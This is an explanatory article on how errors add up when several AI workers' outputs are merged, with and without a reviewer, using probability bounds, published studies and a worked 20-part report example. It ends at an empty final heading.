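# How errors add up across several AI workers, with and without a reviewer

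## What does it mean for a combined answer from several AI workers to fail?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. A multi-agent system runs several copies of such a model, or several different models, on one job. A coordinating program hands out the work, the models work in parallel, and the program merges their results into a single answer. Developers build these systems for jobs too big for one model to process at once, such as checking every file of a large codebase, and for questions where they don't want to rely on a single attempt.

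The user usually sees only the merged answer. How often that answer is wrong depends on how often each copy errs, how many copies there are, how their work is merged, whether anyone checks the pieces, and whether the copies tend to go wrong together. Reliability engineers have long done similar calculations for machines in which some components must all work and others can replace one another. These calculations also apply to AI workers, but a spare copy of a model has the same blind spots as the original.

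### How a program splits and merges the work

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, gained a feature called dynamic workflows in late May 2026. It is a convenient example because the coordinator is an ordinary script that a person can read. The user describes a task, and Claude, the underlying model, writes the script. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives the example of auditing a web application for missing authentication checks. The script asks one model instance to list the relevant files, then starts a fresh instance for each file and collects the findings in a list. One run can start up to 1,000 instances. Each has its own context, the text it works from, which includes its instructions and tool results but not the other instances' conversations.

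The script in the same example can fail silently. An instance that hits an unrecoverable error returns an empty result, and the last line of the script drops empty results from the list. The audit then contains nothing about that file, and a reader could easily assume the file is fine.

Larger runs add checking, as in a case described in Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*. The developer Jarred Sumner used hundreds of AI instances in parallel, with two reviewers on each file, to move Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Anthropic reports that the result was roughly 750,000 lines of code and passed 99.8% of the existing tests. That is a failure if every test must pass, though it could be a success by a less strict standard.

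A *worker* is one model instance that produces one part of an answer, or one attempt at it. A *part* is the piece that one worker delivers, such as the findings on one file. The *aggregated answer* is the single output the program makes by combining the workers' outputs. The *worker error rate*, written p, is the probability that one worker's output is wrong. A worker with p = 5% gets one output in twenty wrong on average on the kind of task used to measure p, but the same model may do much worse on other kinds.

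A *reviewer* is a person, a model or a program that checks outputs before they are accepted. Its *detection rate*, d, is the probability that it flags an output that is wrong. A reviewer that sees 100 wrong outputs and flags 80 has d = 80% and misses the other 20%. Its *false alarm rate*, f, is the probability that it flags an output that is right. Because d is a share of the wrong outputs and f is a share of the right ones, a reviewer with a low f can still raise mostly false alarms. In a batch of 19 right outputs and one wrong one, a reviewer with f = 10% flags about two right outputs and at most one wrong one. Papers on verifiers often call the miss rate, 1 − d, the "false positive rate", because they use "positive" to mean an output that the verifier accepts.

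### Three rules for combining

Suppose there are three workers and one of them is wrong. Is the aggregated answer wrong too?

In an *all-parts task*, each worker has its own part and every part must be right, so one wrong part makes the combined answer fail. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives the example of a request for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 stock index. A lead agent divides the search among workers. If the list gives the wrong board for one company, it isn't the list the user asked for, however good the rest is.

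In a *vote*, all three workers answer the same question and the program takes the most common answer. The two workers that are right outvote the one that is wrong, and the user doesn't find out about the error.

The remaining rule also gives every worker the same question, but a selector (a judge model, a test, or a person) picks one attempt and discards the others. A wrong attempt then does harm only if the selector picks it. With three workers, a blind pick chooses it one time in three, and a good judge hopefully does so less often. *ODSA* (2026) describes a system of this kind. Its coordinator never attempts the problem itself; it sends out fresh calls to the same model and stops when it accepts one of their solutions. The final answer is always one that a worker wrote, so it can't be right if no worker found the right solution.

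| Rule | One of three workers wrong | Two of three workers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every part must be right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Vote on the same question | Right | Wrong if the two agree with each other; a three-way tie if they don't |
| One attempt chosen from many | Wrong only if the selector picks the wrong attempt | Right only if the selector picks the one right attempt |

Names for these arrangements vary. *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes "parallel sectioning", in which workers take different subtasks, from "parallel voting". Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) uses "fan-out-and-synthesize" for splitting a task and "tournament" for having workers compete on the same one. Adding a worker creates another possible point of failure when every part must be right, but adding a voter creates another chance to outvote a mistake. This difference is hard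 to see on a diagram, where the arrangements all look much alike, with several boxes side by side and arrows leading to a final box.

Real systems also mix the rules. Claude Code's built-in research command takes a vote on each claim, removes claims that fail cross-checking, and assembles the rest into a report. Even after the vote, a reader who relies on the whole report needs every remaining claim to be right.

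### Independent tasks and independent errors

The word "independent" causes confusion because the literature uses it in at least three ways. The planner's instructions in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) include the line "Tasks must be independent", which means that a worker can do its subtask without waiting for another's result. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls a system "independent" when its workers don't communicate and the program simply joins their outputs. Only the third meaning concerns probability. Errors are *independent* if one worker being wrong does not change the probability that another is wrong.

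A count shows the difference. Two workers, A and B, each have an error rate of 5%, and they do 400 jobs. Each is wrong on 20 of them. If the errors are independent, B is wrong on 5% of the 20 jobs on which A is wrong, which is one job. The error rates alone do not force that result:

| | A wrong | B wrong | Both wrong | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 20 | 20 | 1 | 39 |
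| B wrong on half of A's wrong jobs | 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A and B always wrong together | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Measuring only the two error rates would not distinguish these rows. Which row is worst depends on how the workers' outputs are combined. If A and B write different parts of one answer, the last column counts the failures, and the independent case has the most. If B is a backup for A, the failures that matter are the jobs on which both fail.

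Workers with separate contexts can still make the same mistakes. Separate contexts prevent a worker from copying another's error, but they don't remove outside causes of error that affect every worker. Suppose a model always answers 95% of questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other 5%. Three copies in separate contexts each have a failure rate of p = 5%. On a question that the model can't do, all three give the same wrong answer, so a vote among them is wrong on 5% of questions, as often as one copy alone.

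Actual models are less extreme than that, though some come close. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 models 529 rough-estimate questions, putting each question to each model about 350 times. On any given question, a model's answers scattered around its usual answer without detectable correlation, as separate samples should. But the usual answer was itself off, and this shared error made up a median of 91% of the variance in error. Averaging the answers of thirty workers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. These were fairly small models making numerical guesses with extended reasoning switched off, so the size of the effect may not carry over to stronger systems, but the mechanism should wherever a model has a stable wrong belief. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) similarly concludes, using algebra, that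 adding agents or varying their prompts will not average away an error component common to all agents on the same base model.

All of that concerns several attempts at one question. On an all-parts task the workers answer different questions, and the evidence is a bit more reassuring. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, had models answer whole sets of questions in many passes and checked whether certain questions tended to be right or wrong on the same passes. Ali detected no such pattern in twelve runs in which every answer had its own random seed (the number that starts the model's random choices). The pattern appeared when all the questions in a pass shared a seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. The models were small, and the test would usually have missed a link among only a handful of questions. It also could not detect a gap in knowledge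 that makes several parts hard at once, because a model's knowledge stays the same from pass to pass. Still, the results suggest looking for the source of shared errors first in what the coordinator gives every worker.

Anthropic's engineers ran into this with their research system. Early on, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic reports that human testers also noticed the agents consistently choosing websites built to rank well in search engines over more authoritative sources. A false figure on such a site could appear in every part of the answer that needed it, even if the workers never communicated.

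### The 20-part report

All the calculations use the same example. A program divides a report, such as a survey of 20 companies, into n = 20 parts and gives each part to a different worker. Each part has a p = 5% chance of being wrong, and the report is right only if all 20 parts are right. The 5% is a round number chosen for easy arithmetic, not a measurement of any particular model.

A combined answer fails if any part of the report that reaches the user is wrong or missing. This definition treats a report with seven wrong parts the same as a report with one. A wrong part doesn't count if a reviewer catches it and someone repairs it before the report reaches the user. Flagging a correct part by mistake is not itself a failure, but it takes time, and a bad repair could make the part wrong.

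The example also assumes that the coordinator splits the task sensibly and merges the parts without damage. In many systems the coordinator is itself a language model, and it can do either job badly. In the benchmark of *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which traces failures of multi-agent systems back to the agent responsible, coordinating and planning agents account for 18–29% of failures. A real 20-part report would carry this risk in addition to the risk of worker errors.

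How many errors should the user expect? On average, 20 × 0.05 = 1. This holds whether or not the errors are independent, because averages simply add up. The chance that the report contains any error is another matter, and an average of one wrong part is compatible with very different values of it:

- If every report had exactly one wrong part, each of the 20 equally often, every report would fail.
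- If the errors are independent, about 64% of reports fail (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). Some of those have two or three wrong parts, which balances the 36% that have none.
- If all 20 workers were always right together or wrong together, only 5% of reports would fail, but those would be wrong from beginning to end.

Which of the two numbers matters depends on what the report is for. A list of sales prospects with one bad entry in 20 is still useful, so its owner will care about the expected number of errors. A list of medicines that a patient must not take comes closer to failing as a whole if even one entry is wrong.

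Some benchmarks score both whole answers and individual entries. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had AI systems fill in large tables from the web and counted a table as a success only if it had no wrong, missing or surplus entries. The best system succeeded on 5.1% of tables, even though scores for individual entries could approach 80% with enough retries. *Web2BigTable* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a later system, with a coordinator and parallel workers, on the same benchmark. It got 38.5% of tables entirely right, with an entry-level score of about 80%. If errors were spread evenly and independently across tables at that rate, even a table of just 20 entries would be perfect only about 1% of the time, so the errors must have been concentrated in some of the tables.

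## How fast does the chance of failure grow when nobody checks?

Suppose the program joins the 20 parts and sends the report straight to the user, and each worker is wrong 5% of the time. How much more often the whole report is wrong depends partly on how often several errors occur in the same report. That is hard to measure, so it helps to start with a limit that holds however often it happens.

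### The union bound

Imagine 100 reports that match the averages exactly. Part 1 is wrong in five of them, part 2 is wrong in five (perhaps the same five, perhaps others), and so on up to part 20. Someone lists the reports with a bad part 1, then those with a bad part 2, and carries on to the end. The list has 100 entries, and every failed report is on it at least once. A report with three bad parts is on it three times, but repeats only make the list longer, so there can't be more failed reports than entries. For n workers with error rate p, this gives

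P(failure) ≤ np

With unequal error rates, the right-hand side is their sum, p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> + … + p<sub>n</sub>. This is the *union bound*, or Boole's inequality. It holds even if the workers' errors are not independent, so a report with five parts at 5% each fails at most 25% of the time.

With 20 parts the bound is 100%, which is useless because no probability can exceed 100%. The true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 100%, depending on how the errors overlap.

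The bound is more helpful for working out how good the workers need to be. If the user wants a 20-part report to fail at most 5% of the time, a failure rate of 0.25% per part (5% divided by 20) is enough, however the errors depend on each other. If the errors are independent, the allowed rate is only slightly higher, at 0.256%. So for the whole report to be as dependable as one worker now is on one part, each worker has to be wrong about a twentieth as often. Statisticians call this division the Bonferroni method and use it when they want several estimates all to be right at once.

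### The exact chance when errors are independent

The report is right only if every part is right. Part 1 is right in 95% of reports. If the errors are independent, part 2 is right in 95% of those, which leaves 90.25% of reports with both parts right, and each further part multiplies the figure by 0.95 again. For n workers the chance that everything is right is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

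With unequal rates it is 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − p<sub>n</sub>).

| Workers (n) | Union bound, p = 5% | Exact, p = 5% | Union bound, p = 1% | Exact, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 25% | 22.6% | 5% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 50% | 40.1% | 10% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 100% | 64.2% | 20% | 18.2% |
| 50 | 250% (no use) | 92.3% | 50% | 39.5% |

The union bound is close to the exact figure when np is small, but overestimates it by more as np grows, because it counts a report with several errors once for each error.

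A correction is to subtract one for every *pair* of wrong parts in the same report. A report with two wrong parts then counts 2 − 1 = 1, as it should. A report with three wrong parts has three pairs, so it counts as zero, and with four it counts as minus two. The corrected total can therefore be too low but never too high. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of workers, and two independent workers are both wrong with probability p², so the exact figure lies between two limits:

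np − n(n − 1)p²/2 ≤ P(failure) ≤ np

For ten workers at 1%, the limits are 9.55% and 10%. For 20 workers at 5% they are 52.5% and 100%, which is a lot less informative, and for 50 workers at 5% the lower limit is negative. As a rule of thumb, the union bound is too high by at most about half of np, taken as a fraction of the bound itself. At np = 0.1 that is 5%, and few people know their workers' error rates that precisely anyway. (Without independence the upper limit still holds, but the lower one needs the actual rate at which pairs of workers fail together in place of p².)

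Failure becomes more likely than success when (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> falls below one half, which happens once the number of workers n exceeds ln 2 divided by −ln(1 − p). For small p this threshold is about 0.69/p, because −ln(1 − p) is close to p. With p = 5%, a report of 13 parts fails 48.7% of the time and one of 14 parts fails 51.2%. With p = 1%, the chance of failure passes 50% at 69 parts. Cutting each worker's error rate to a fifth therefore allows a report about five times as long at the same risk.

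The same approximation turns (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> into e<sup>−np</sup>, so when error rates are small, the chance of failure depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of errors. A report with 100 parts, each with a 1% chance of error, fails 63.4% of the time. That is almost the same as for a report with 20 parts at 5% each, because both average one error.

Unequal error rates raise the chance of failure somewhat. Suppose 19 of the workers have an error rate of 3% and one, who has a much harder company to research, has a rate of 43%. The average is still one wrong part per report, but independent errors now make 68% of reports fail instead of 64%. When errors are independent, equal rates always give the lowest chance of failure for a given average, so 64% is the minimum for these workers if they average 5%.

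### How much worse can a team be than one worker?

If each of n workers fails with probability p, the union bound limits the team's probability of failure to np, so the team fails at most n times as often as one worker. The team's probability of failure also can't exceed 1, so the team fails at most 1/p times as often as one worker. Both limits hold under any dependence between the workers' errors, and the smaller one applies.

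At p = 5% the second limit is 20, so the report can't fail more than 20 times as often as a single part, however many workers there are. When errors are independent, the ratio stays below both limits. It is 4.5 for five workers, 8 for ten, 12.8 for 20 and 18.5 for 50.

The ratio grows more slowly than n because a new worker can spoil a report only if it was still right. For independent errors, the ratio is the sum 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …, with one term per worker. Adding a second worker raises the failure rate by almost five percentage points, while adding a 21st raises it by less than two, since most of the reports have already failed. A large "error amplification" figure therefore requires workers that are good individually. If Kim and colleagues' 17.2-fold figure for one type of agent system were this ratio, it would require at least 18 workers and an individual error rate below 5.8%.

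### Lusser's law and what belongs in the product

Engineers met the same problem in machines long before AI workers existed. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, recount that the first ten German V-1 missiles all exploded on the launch pad or fell short into the English Channel, although their builders had tried to use high-quality parts. Robert Lusser, a consultant the builders called in, worked out that if a system needs all its components to work, its reliability is the product of the components' reliabilities. This rule, now known as Lusser's law, assumes that the components fail independently. A system that needs two components, with reliabilities of 95% and 80%, works 76% of the time, which is less often than either component alone.

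The product has to include everything that can spoil the result, not only the workers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which a coordinating model directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. In 26 of those runs, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinator, and in 25 of the 26 the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who labeled the data mostly blamed one of the other agents. In the 20-part report, a merging step that goes wrong 5% of the time would act as a 21st part and raise the failure rate from 64% to 66%, and a step that fails more often would raise it much more.

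The formula also applies to one worker that has to get a series of steps right. Wang and colleagues point out that with 99% success at each step, the chance of getting every step right falls below one half at 69 steps.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, extended this to continuous time. He used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents on tasks and records how long the same tasks take people. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task, so doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Under this model, the longest task an agent can do with 80% reliability should be about 0.32 times as long as the longest it can do with 50% reliability.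 METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, which is a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

### Does the risk stay constant from step to step?

The risk of error at the next step changes sharply after an agent makes a mistake, so the error rate isn't constant. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 agent runs, with human-checked labels of individual steps for the software engineering and computer-use runs. A step counted as wrong if the agent's decision was mistaken given the evidence it had and led away from any path to a solution.

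| | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

When errors cluster, putting the average error rate into the all-parts formula gives too pessimistic a result for a task that a single error ruins. The average includes errors after the first, which can't make the task fail again. Suppose each step's risk depends only on whether the previous step was right, with the software engineering figures above. Across runs of 28 steps, the average length in that group, 4.7% of steps would be wrong. Using that average in the formula gives a prediction that 26% of runs would have no error, when the actual share would be about 43%. The formula should instead use the chance of a first error, meaning the chance that a step goes wrong when all earlier steps were right.

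In many tasks, agents can also recover from an error, so the risk of failure after one matters a great deal. Rahman and colleagues found that 69.5% of runs with a first mistake never solved the task. A formula that counts any error as fatal would wrongly score the other 30.5% as failures. Software engineering agents still solved the task 72% of the time after a first mistake, while computer-use agents did so 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute this difference to feedback, because a programming agent can see from a failing test that something is wrong even when its own reasoning has missed it. About 43% of the failed runs had no clear turning point and went wrong gradually, so the idea of a single fatal step doesn't fit every run either.

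Wrong steps would tend to follow wrong steps in data pooled across tasks even if no mistake made later ones more likely, because hard tasks produce many wrong steps and easy tasks few. Wang and colleagues raise this problem with most of the published evidence. In one of their examples, a coding agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time in general but only 57.2% after a failed edit, which might just mean that some files are harder to edit.

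Planting the errors in an experiment avoids this problem. For *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues gave models the knowledge and plan that a task needed, then inserted wrong answers into the record of the models' earlier work. Accuracy on later steps fell, so earlier errors cause at least part of the rise. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They also read failures on three agent benchmarks by hand and judged that 20% to 48% looked similar, though they warn that judging whether a given step was correct is subjective. It is unknown how much of the jump from 3% to 40% self-conditioning explains.

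The risk *before* any error is harder to estimate. In February 2026, Ord gave up his constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and accepted a new fit to the METR data that used a Weibull curve. This curve has an extra number, k, for how the risk changes over time. The risk is constant if k is 1, falls if k is lower, and rises if k is higher. The fit gave a k of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, which would mean that an agent's risk of failure falls as it gets further into a task.

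*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a fall in the average risk of failure can't establish that individual tasks get safer as they go on. Suppose half of the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at every step and half carry 20%. The average risk at the first step is 10.5%. After ten steps, most of the hard tasks have failed and those left are mostly easy, so the average risk has dropped to 3%, even though each task's risk per step is unchanged.

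Zhao's remedy is to run the same task twice. If the risk of failure is constant and the two runs are independent apart from sharing a task, both succeed as often as a single run does on tasks twice as long. If a single run's success rate falls to that level on tasks less than twice as long, the risk rises within a task. In the older of METR's two data releases, this happened at about 1.3 times the original length for the median frontier model, and all five frontier models showed rising risk by this test. The results from the newer release were less clear, since three of the five models for which Zhao could compare runs from separate batches showed a rise, but none of ten did when he kept only the tasks that METR had timed with people.

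The test also relies on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, such as that hard tasks are equally common at every length. Even a real effect might only mean that difficulty grows faster than the time people need. It is still unclear whether risk rises or falls before the first error. For now, a constant rate is a reasonable default for short stretches of work, but a poor basis for predicting 99% reliability on long ones.

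### When one worker's mistake reaches another

If the workers on the 20-part report have separate contexts, they can't see each other's output or copy each other's mistakes, so any snowballing stays inside one part. The snowballing affects how p grows with the size of a part, but not the formula for combining the parts.

Errors can snowball across workers that pass material to one another. Wang and colleagues traced the origins of errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Commonly, one agent had a wrong belief in its plan or notes and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. In the larger of the study's two collections of runs, the original error typically entered 18% of the way through a run. In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs,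 but no response fully removed the error.

A language model annotated the runs, and no human checked its consistency. However, in the runs that also had independent human labels, the origin it picked was within one step of the human label 59% of the time. The sample also included only failed runs, so it left out any in which an agent caught its error and recovered completely. We therefore can't use these counts to estimate how often agents recover.

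Wang and colleagues use a simple model with made-up rates to show how much recovery would help. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If errors never go away, about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without failing for good. If each step also gives a 25% chance of removing the error, about 60% do.

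## How much does a reviewer who misses some errors help?

Now add a reviewer who checks each of the 20 parts before the report reaches the user. Suppose the reviewer flags 80% of the wrong parts and none of the right ones, and someone repairs every flagged part perfectly. Out of every 100 parts, five start out wrong. The reviewer catches four of them on average, and one stays wrong. The *residual error rate*, p', is the probability that a part is still wrong after review and any repair. Under these generous assumptions

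p' = p(1 − d)

which gives 5% × 20% = 1%. The reviewed report is still an all-parts task, only with better parts, so if the remaining errors are independent

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))<sup>n</sup>

A reviewer who removes 80% of the errors reduces the share of 20-part reports that fail from 64.2% to 18.2%. Failures fall by only 72% because a report with two or three wrong parts still fails if the reviewer misses any of them.

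### How good does the reviewer have to be?

A reviewer lowers the error rate in the all-parts formula but doesn't change the formula's form. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors has the same effect as using workers who make a fifth as many, so the report can be about five times as long with the same risk of containing an error.

| Detection rate (d) | Residual error rate (p') | 20 parts: reports that fail | 100 parts: reports that fail |
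|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 5% | 64.2% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 39.7% | 92.0% |
| 80% | 1% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 95% | 0.25% | 4.9% | 22.1% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

Even a small error rate after review can matter. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a program that answers questions from the guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology and checks each claim with a model. Experts examined 100 claims that the checker had accepted and found five errors, which led to an estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 out of 14,274. The errors were small, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. But if errors were independent, 48% of answers made of 20 accepted claims would contain at least one. Because the experts found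 only five errors, the estimate is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.7% to 6.7%, which corresponds to between 13% and 75% of such answers.

The union bound gives a quick way to work out the detection rate a report needs. The expected number of errors left after review is np(1 − d), and the chance of failure can't exceed it. If the user will accept a failure rate of δ, it is enough that np(1 − d) ≤ δ, which rearranges to

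d ≥ 1 − δ/(np)

For the 20-part report, np is 1, so a target of δ = 5% needs a detection rate of about 95% (94.9% exactly, if errors are independent). A 100-part report from the same workers needs 99%, while 20 parts from workers with a 1% error rate need only 75%. Doubling the length of the report halves the share of errors the reviewer can miss and still meet the target. A reviewer who catches 95% of errors misses a quarter as many as one who catches 80%.

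The bound holds even if errors cluster, as long as d is the detection rate on the errors these workers actually make. Anchan and Sen's mathematical model of multi-agent systems (*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, 2026) lowers the reviewer's detection rate in proportion to the probability that the reviewer shares the cause of the worker's error. If that probability is 20%, a reviewer with a nominal rate of 95% catches 76% of errors.

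A reviewer who checks only the parts can't catch errors introduced when they are merged. If merging goes wrong 5% of the time and nobody checks the result, the failure rate with a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors in the parts rises from 18.2% to 22.3%. Even a perfect review of the parts couldn't bring it below 5%.

### Failed repairs and false alarms

So far every flagged part has come back right, and the reviewer has never flagged good work. Real reviewers and repairs are less reliable than that. Let r be the probability that a repair makes a flagged wrong part right. A wrong part ends up right only if the reviewer flags it and the repair works, which happens with probability dr. Let b be the probability that revising a right part breaks it. A right part ends up wrong only if the reviewer flags it by mistake and the revision breaks it, which happens with probability fb. Adding up the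 wrong parts that stay wrong and the right parts that become wrong gives

p' = p(1 − dr) + (1 − p)fb

The share of errors a reviewer removes is the share it catches multiplied by the share of those it repairs correctly, so poor repairs hurt just as much as poor detection. A reviewer who caught every error but failed to repair one in ten would still leave 9.5% of the 20-part reports wrong.

If an equally good worker repairs each detected error with a fresh attempt, the repair rate r might be as high as 95%. With 80% detection, Anchan and Sen's formula for a single retry then gives a residual error rate of 1.2%, only slightly worse than with perfect repair. Measured repair rates are much lower. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) tested five models on maths and science questions. In some tests copies of a model debated each other, and in others one model reviewed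 its own answer. When a model changed an answer, the new answer was wrong 53% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark. With r = 30%, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors would cut the failure rate of the 20-part report only from 64% to 54%.

Many of these questions were hard for the models that got them wrong, so a second attempt was unlikely to succeed anyway. A part that went wrong through a random slip should be easier to fix. But difficulty may not be the whole explanation. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) used an oracle to guide the revision of multiple-choice answers, which removed the need to detect errors. Two of the models still fixed only about 17% of their wrong answers, while guessing again at random would have fixed 33%.

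False alarms add errors of their own. Take d = 80%, r = 90% and f = b = 10%, and compare ordinary workers with very good ones:

| Per 10,000 parts | Worker error rate 5% | Worker error rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong before review and still wrong after it | 140 | 28 |
| Right before review and wrong after it | 95 | 99 |
| Total wrong after review | 235 (2.35%) | 127 (1.27%) |
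| 20-part reports that fail without review | 64.2% | 18.2% |
| 20-part reports that fail with review | 37.8% | 22.6% |

Review helps the ordinary workers a good deal, though much less than the simple formula promised. It makes the very good workers worse.

The 10% figures are not especially pessimistic. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) measured b directly for two models that answer questions about images. Between 1% and 8% of right answers became wrong after a false alarm, depending on the model and the kind of review. Programs can be more fragile. In *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), a model revised 357 programs that already passed their tests and broke 28 of them. When the model also received material from another model, it broke 100. For f, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that strict AI reviewers rejected 41% to 58% of correct code.

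### When does review do harm?

Review makes parts worse on average when it breaks more right parts than it fixes wrong ones, that is, when (1 − p)fb is greater than pdr. Solving for the worker error rate, review does harm if

p < fb/(fb + dr)

In the example above, the threshold is 0.01/0.73, or about 1.4%. Review is most likely to do harm when workers are good, because there are few errors to fix and many right outputs to spoil. Reitich derives the same condition in terms of success rates and points out how strict it is. When 95% of outputs are right to begin with, there are 19 right ones for every wrong one, so a reviewer who breaks more than one in 19 of the right outputs lowers accuracy even if they fix every error.

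Reitich also reanalyses an older test in which GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 maths problems correctly, then reviewed its own answers and ended up with 183 correct. The review could have fixed at most the nine wrong answers, so it must have broken between eight and 17 correct ones. The published totals don't narrow that range, so the review could have fixed every original error and still lowered the score.

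Finding the threshold for a particular system only requires counting how many wrong answers become right (dr) and how many right answers become wrong (fb), without measuring d, r, f and b separately. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, did this for 29 open-weight models that reviewed their own answers without any new information. Accepting every revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes/no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports similar counts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on hard questions, using two published methods. CoVe has the model answer checking questions about its own draft, and RARR revises the draft against retrieved evidence.

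*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. A worker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved 52 of 100 olympiad maths problems. Different reviewers judged the same 100 solutions, and the worker revised each rejected solution once. When the worker model reviewed its own solutions, it caught 41 of the 48 wrong ones but also rejected 18 of the 52 right ones. Revision fixed nine solutions and broke three, a gain too small to be statistically significant. A model from another developer, gpt-oss-20b, caught only 27 of the wrong solutions but rejected just one right one. Revision fixed 12 solutions and broke none, raising accuracy from 52% to 64%.

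| Worker and review | Wrong answers fixed (dr) | Right answers broken (fb) | Review does harm if the worker error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20-part example | 72% | 1% | 1.4% |
| Zhang: Olmo-3.1-32B, reading questions | 20.7% | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| Zhang: Llama-3.1-70B, reading questions | 35.0% | 5.4% | 13.5% |
| *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*: RARR | 47.1% | 4.5% | 8.7% |
| *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*: CoVe | 40.8% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
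| Tanveer: worker reviews itself | 18.8% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Tanveer: gpt-oss-20b reviews | 25.0% | 0% | No harm observed |

Zhang's two models had initial error rates of 14% (Olmo) and 11% (Llama), so review helped Olmo and hurt Llama, even though Llama fixed a larger share of its errors. For workers with a 5% error rate, every measured procedure in the table except the last would do harm if its rates carried over. They may not carry over, because a model that is right 95% of the time is working on easier material, and revision may break fewer of its right answers.

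The zero in the last row is also uncertain, because it comes from 52 right answers and the true rate of damage could be as high as about 6%. At a 5% worker error rate, breaking 1.3% of the right answers would cancel the benefit of fixing 25% of the wrong ones. Tanveer's self-review result depends partly on luck, since the worker left unchanged 15 of the 18 right solutions that the review rejected. The three it changed all became wrong, and if it had changed and spoiled all 18, accuracy would have dropped to 43%.

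A reviewer's *precision* is the share of its flags that point to real errors. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) shows that acting on flags helps only if precision exceeds b/(r + b). With r = 90% and b = 10%, more than one flag in ten must point to a real error. In the example, 30% of flags are real when workers err 5% of the time, so the reviewer helps. When workers err 1% of the time, only 7.5% of flags are real, and the same reviewer does harm. Hegde tested an old, small model, LLaMA-2-7B, on school maths and found a repair rate of 12.3%. Even a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have gained only about five percentage points.

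If the reviewer's rates stay the same, each repeat of the review moves the error rate closer to fb/(fb + dr), the threshold below which review does harm. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the equivalent result for accuracy. Starting from 5%, the error rate in the example falls to 2.35%, then 1.63%, then 1.44%, and eventually settles at 1.37%. Starting from 1%, it rises to the same value. Later rounds probably do worse, because the errors that survive the first round tend to be those the reviewer is bad at spotting. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), extra rounds of AI review on documents with planted errors raised the detection rate slightly but raised false alarms much faster, and a single round gave the best balance of the two.

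### Retrying until the reviewer accepts

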